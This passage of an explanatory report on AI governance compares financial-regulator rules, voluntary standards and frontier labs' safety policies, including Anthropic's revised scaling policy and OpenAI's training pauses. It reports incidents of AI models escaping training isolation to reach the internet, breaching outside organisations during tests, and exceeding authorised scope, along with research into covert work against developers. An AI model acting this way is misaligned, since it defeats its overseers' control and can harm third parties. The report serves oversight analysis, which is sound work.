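Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures and near misses. If the retailer were a bank, its blocked €4,000 refund might count as a near miss. A regulator that collected such reports from many firms could notice that one supplier's tool had switched from cents to euros for all its customers, which a single firm would struggle to see.

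In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for financial services. The regulator reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because the FCA leaves firms to judge what is proportionate. A manager knows that review mustn't become box-ticking but has to guess which sample size or error rate would satisfy a supervisor. The advantage of this approach is that a small adviser with one chatbot doesn't have to copy a bank's procedures, and the FCA can revise examples faster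 than rules.

Few firms have yet tested the limits of the regime. Legal 500 reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

### Two general standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI through policies, risk assessments, records and internal audits. Any organisation can adopt it voluntarily and pay an outside body to certify its compliance. The standard requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and its reference controls include event logs and a way for staff to report concerns. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

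The standard has no separate rules for agents. A certificate offers some reassurance about a supplier because it is evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but it doesn't certify that a particular agent is safe. If the retailer's supplier has a certificate, the retailer should ask whether it covers the team that builds the refund agent.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. The 2023 text groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations document roles, make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and define, assess and document human oversight. It also recommends making someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended.

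This fits agents reasonably well, although NIST wrote it before many companies used them. In early 2026 the agency asked the public how to secure agents and published a concept paper on how they should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. Both documents were requests for ideas and set no requirements.

### Three questions compared

| | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | FCA | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework |
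|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Organisations that deploy agents in Singapore | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Financial firms it regulates | Organisations that adopt it | Organisations that adopt it |
| What force does it have in December 2026? | Guidance | Law, but the high-risk duties have not started | Law for firms and senior managers; the October examples are guidance | Voluntary, with certification | Voluntary |
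| Must there be a named owner? | Advises a clear division of responsibility | No, but specific people must oversee the system | Yes, a senior manager answers for each area | Roles need holders, but each agent needn't have an owner | Advises documented roles and responsible executives |
| Must a person approve certain actions? | Advises checkpoints | Only matches from remote biometric identification | No general rule; the firm decides | No | No |
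| Must oversight be shown to work? | Advises regular audits of it | The provider must show that people can oversee the system | Managers need evidence of reasonable steps, with no set test | Auditors check the management system | Advises assessing it |

EU and British rules focus on different people. Under Article 26, the retailer could assign oversight to a trained service employee with the authority to halt the tool, while the executive who decided to buy it took little part. The British regime starts with that executive. A company needs both people, because the employee can't reverse a bad decision to adopt the tool, and the executive won't be monitoring it outside office hours.

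Laws and standards mostly leave approval of individual actions to the deployer, which seems right. A law can't easily specify which refunds a person should review, and a retailer's answer would change with its prices. An FCA review of AI in cybersecurity, summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), likewise treats human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on permissions as examples of guardrails.

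The rules are weakest on the third question. None of the five instruments requires a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The retailer would learn more about its oversight from its ten planted requests a month than any of these instruments requires it to find out.

### Paperwork or safety

Critics object that such duties produce documents instead of safety. An inspector can check in minutes whether a policy names an overseer, but needs much longer to find out whether the overseer notices problems. A firm with limited time will therefore put its effort into the document. Green thinks oversight policies can do harm as well as fail to help.

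Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA has warned firms against relying too much on manual review, which can give them false comfort while the underlying problem remains. According to Mondaq, a firm that relies on a person to prevent bad outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how it deploys the model.

But postponing the paperwork also caused trouble. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks appeared. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. A regulator that favours early governance chose these examples and gave no counts or comparison of losses, so they show how missing paperwork can cause harm but not how often it does.

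Older kinds of regulation provide better evidence. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied US states that made factories write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, generally without forcing them to carry the plans out. Factories under these rules cut their reported releases more than others did. Planning alone can apparently change behaviour, perhaps because someone has to look for the problem to write about it. However, the factories reported their own releases, so some of the reduction may have come from changes in reporting.

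Inspections have stronger support. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar eligible workplaces they had not chosen. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* reports 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces. Inspections involve more than paperwork, though, because inspectors can impose penalties. Both studies also concern physical hazards that inspectors understood well, whereas few supervisors have much experience of AI agents.

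If these results carry over, duties to document oversight would help most where writing the document makes someone look for gaps and an outsider later checks the work. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to examine firms' use of AI more closely, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Nobody can judge the effect of the EU's high-risk duties until they begin.

A regulator could also ask what share of planted errors employees caught in the past year and who chose the errors, instead of asking for a statement that employees review large refunds. Firms would be tempted to plant easy errors, so an outsider would have to supply some of them. The retailer already collects most of these figures, and reporting them would take less time than writing another policy.

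## Do internal safety rules hold under commercial pressure?

AI laboratories are the hardest test of whether internal safety rules hold, because they write most of their own rules, decide when those rules apply and can rewrite them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work for safety reasons, mostly for a few weeks and after something had gone wrong. That year, Anthropic also dropped a promise that could have forced it to stop for much longer. OpenAI began rewriting its main safety policy just as one of its models approached the policy's highest threshold.

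### Why promises get harder to keep

Suppose delaying a model to finish a safeguard would cost a laboratory $100 million in profit. Releasing the model without the safeguard carries a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If the laboratory would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million. On average, releasing the model therefore leaves the laboratory $50 million better off and everyone else $450 million worse off.

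A public promise to delay changes this calculation, because a laboratory that breaks it loses the trust of staff, customers and regulators. In this example, the laboratory keeps its promise if the lost trust would cost it more than $50 million. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would now cost $200 million, the lost trust would have to cost more than $150 million. A laboratory can therefore keep a promise for years and then break it when it matters most. It can also lose less trust by revising the promise before it has to break it.

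Competition also gives a laboratory a reasonable argument for going ahead. If its rivals would cause four-fifths of the same damage anyway, the delay prevents only $100 million of expected damage, which is no more than the delay costs. But every laboratory can make this argument about the others, and each relies on its own estimate of what its rivals will do.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic tied safeguards to what its models could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and release. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI,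 compares it with the earlier terms.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | It lacks the safeguards that its models' capabilities call for | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong argument that the risk is contained, or all rivals with such models have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match |
| If rivals are less careful | A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards | Anthropic needn't adopt the strongest safeguards in the first place |
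| Protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that don't bind the company |

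A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Even for such a model, Anthropic's duty to delay while in the lead ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic justifies the change mainly by arguing that if it paused while rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, adds that the old thresholds were too ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. A single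 company may also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. The think tank RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has passed a threshold if the declaration could trigger a pause.

Critics of the change focus on the lost pledge. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a public promise. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies a release will attract less attention. Other companies copied Anthropic's policy and may now copy the change. Anthropic could have offered firmer commitments in exchange, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval to release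 models above a certain capability.

Williams and Freund still took a fairly positive view, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. The old pledge was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy it could also do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

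The timing is more troubling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. It did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covers some of the same issues. But outsiders can't tell whether the company removed the threshold because it had learned that the design was bad or because it wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it.

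Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025 to comply with the old policy, and it considers their cost reasonable. The old policy therefore changed the company's behaviour when compliance was affordable, but Anthropic withdrew the more demanding parts before they applied. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and at least one revision made it stricter. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

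### Who stopped work, and why

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a stricter rule on paper. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

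The rule had weaknesses from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase. A critical essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

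On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. On 18 August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

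The rule called for a halt in development, but some Astra training was running under stricter controls by 18 August. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply because it hadn't found the model to be Critical. By the time it made that finding, it had restarted the largest run and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It did apply its strictest security requirements to Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical. But a company can comply with such a rule without ever halting completely if it decides both when the threshold has been reached and what response is adequate.

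The July breach of Hugging Face probably did more to cause the pause than the rule did. OpenAI says it paused after the incident to strengthen its research systems. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's abilities added urgency, and outside pressure may have too, since several leading safety experts had signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, in the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching its thresholds.

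The September halt has a clearer cause. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The expanded monitoring worked, but the network isolation that OpenAI had strengthened over the summer failed about three weeks after the largest run restarted.

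Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of judgement than the pauses, because a test result prompted the decision before the model reached customers. But shelving the release was easier than holding back the company's only advanced model would have been, because OpenAI had begun selling an earlier version of Astra that month.

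Anthropic also acted after an incident. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. By the end of August it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its policy probably required none of this, because the duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, but Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

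OpenAI's announcements in August and September 2026 don't name the person or committee that ordered the first pause. The framework gives that authority to the company's leaders, so the people with most to gain from speed decide when to stop and restart. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, along with two other senior people who had worked on safety, so the leaders may also hear fewer objections in future.

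Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. By that reasoning, a pause's length is a poor measure of its strictness. But the two pauses of known length, which lasted two weeks and 11 days, show only that a laboratory will accept a short delay after a frightening incident. They are weak evidence that it would accept a year's delay while a rival moved ahead.

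The new safeguards also have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. A company under pressure might find it easier to cut that spending quietly than to cancel a pause publicly, so outsiders should ask about monitoring as well as pauses.

### What can make a laboratory keep its rules

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like the one the drone team kept. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

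By 18 November, OpenAI had set out a safety-case process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The process requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases. The company had also built a central control that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control makes it easier to carry out a decision to stop, but somebody still has to make that decision.

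A safety case can require the team that wants to continue to prove that doing so is safe. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. A safety case can force a team to stop only if someone outside the team can reject it. Nuclear operators typically have to satisfy a regulator, but OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough.

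Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in such an argument. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will test whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
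- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems, which is far more than outsiders normally see. METR's work on the largest run could reveal a problem while OpenAI can still act on it. But the announced arrangements don't let evaluators halt a run. Their influence comes from what they can publish, so the right to publish without the company's approval matters as much as access. As of December the work was only in its first phase, so it's too early to tell whether OpenAI will change a decision because of an unwelcome finding.

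Anthropic's policy has clearer terms for outside reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticism as long as they protect confidential information. However, Anthropic is required to use them only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or, since April, if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company may release the model before that period ends.

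A board of directors has more power, because it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but it has limited information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible because that is the argument a company under pressure is most likely to use. But directors who rely on a report that managers wrote may have little real authority, despite their formal powers. They would have more control if they received the outside review before they voted, which Anthropic says it will try to work towards.

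President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord, so the accord may already have had some effect. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that withdrew would risk public criticism and, depending on who is president, the president's displeasure.

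Illinois's audit law, SB 315, can compel a laboratory to submit to outside checks even after its managers have lost interest. It also partly addresses pressure from rivals, because every company it covers bears the same burden. But an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own policy would have passed Anthropic both before and after it dropped the pledge. To prevent that kind of retreat, a law would have to set a minimum standard or give an outsider a say in policy changes.

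The laboratories say they want binding rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief of global affairs calls for mandatory national requirements and promises support for state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026). This fits the argument about rivals, since a company has less to lose from a rule that also binds its competitors. But it doesn't prove the company would support a strict rule once legislators had written one.

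A state can also go to court, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, the firm could have to bear more of the harm it causes, which would reduce the incentive to break a promise.

### A company that nobody is watching

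When Anthropic rewrote its policy, Williams and Freund compared the old and new terms and published their criticism. The retailer faces the same temptation as the laboratories on a smaller scale, but if its head of customer service stopped the phone calls that protect customers from refund thieves, probably only its own staff and its outside auditor would notice.

In late November she asks the finance director to raise the ceiling on the refund agent's open safety debt from €100,000 to €120,000. The current ceiling blocks her goodwill vouchers, which she expects to earn €30,000 before Christmas. The engineer who was going to make photographs compulsory has been busy with the website. Her request may be reasonable, but she is asking to change the rule because it has begun to restrict her, as it was meant to.

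The retailer can agree in advance that anyone may tighten a safety rule at once, but that a looser rule takes effect only after 30 days. If she asked for a higher ceiling on 25 November, it would apply from Christmas Day, too late for this year's vouchers. She would have little reason to ask unless she thought the ceiling was wrong in general. In an emergency she could still request an exception, which would have an end date and a named person responsible for the decision. A similar delay at a laboratory would give its board and outside critics time to object before a weaker policy took effect.

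The retailer also has some advantages over a laboratory. It can set its limits in euros and count its errors, which leaves less room to argue about whether it has crossed a threshold. It also can't easily use the argument about rivals, because its customers benefit fully from its phone calls even if another shop pays refunds to thieves.

The retailer can also let somebody else enforce a rule. For example, its contract with the courier could require a photograph with every damage claim. The courier would then refuse claims without one, however busy the retailer was before Christmas. The retailer should be equally careful about relying on its supplier's promises. Anthropic's policy had five versions in force between February and July 2026, so a debt card that cites a supplier's safety policy should name the version, and the retailer should review the card whenever the supplier changes the policy.
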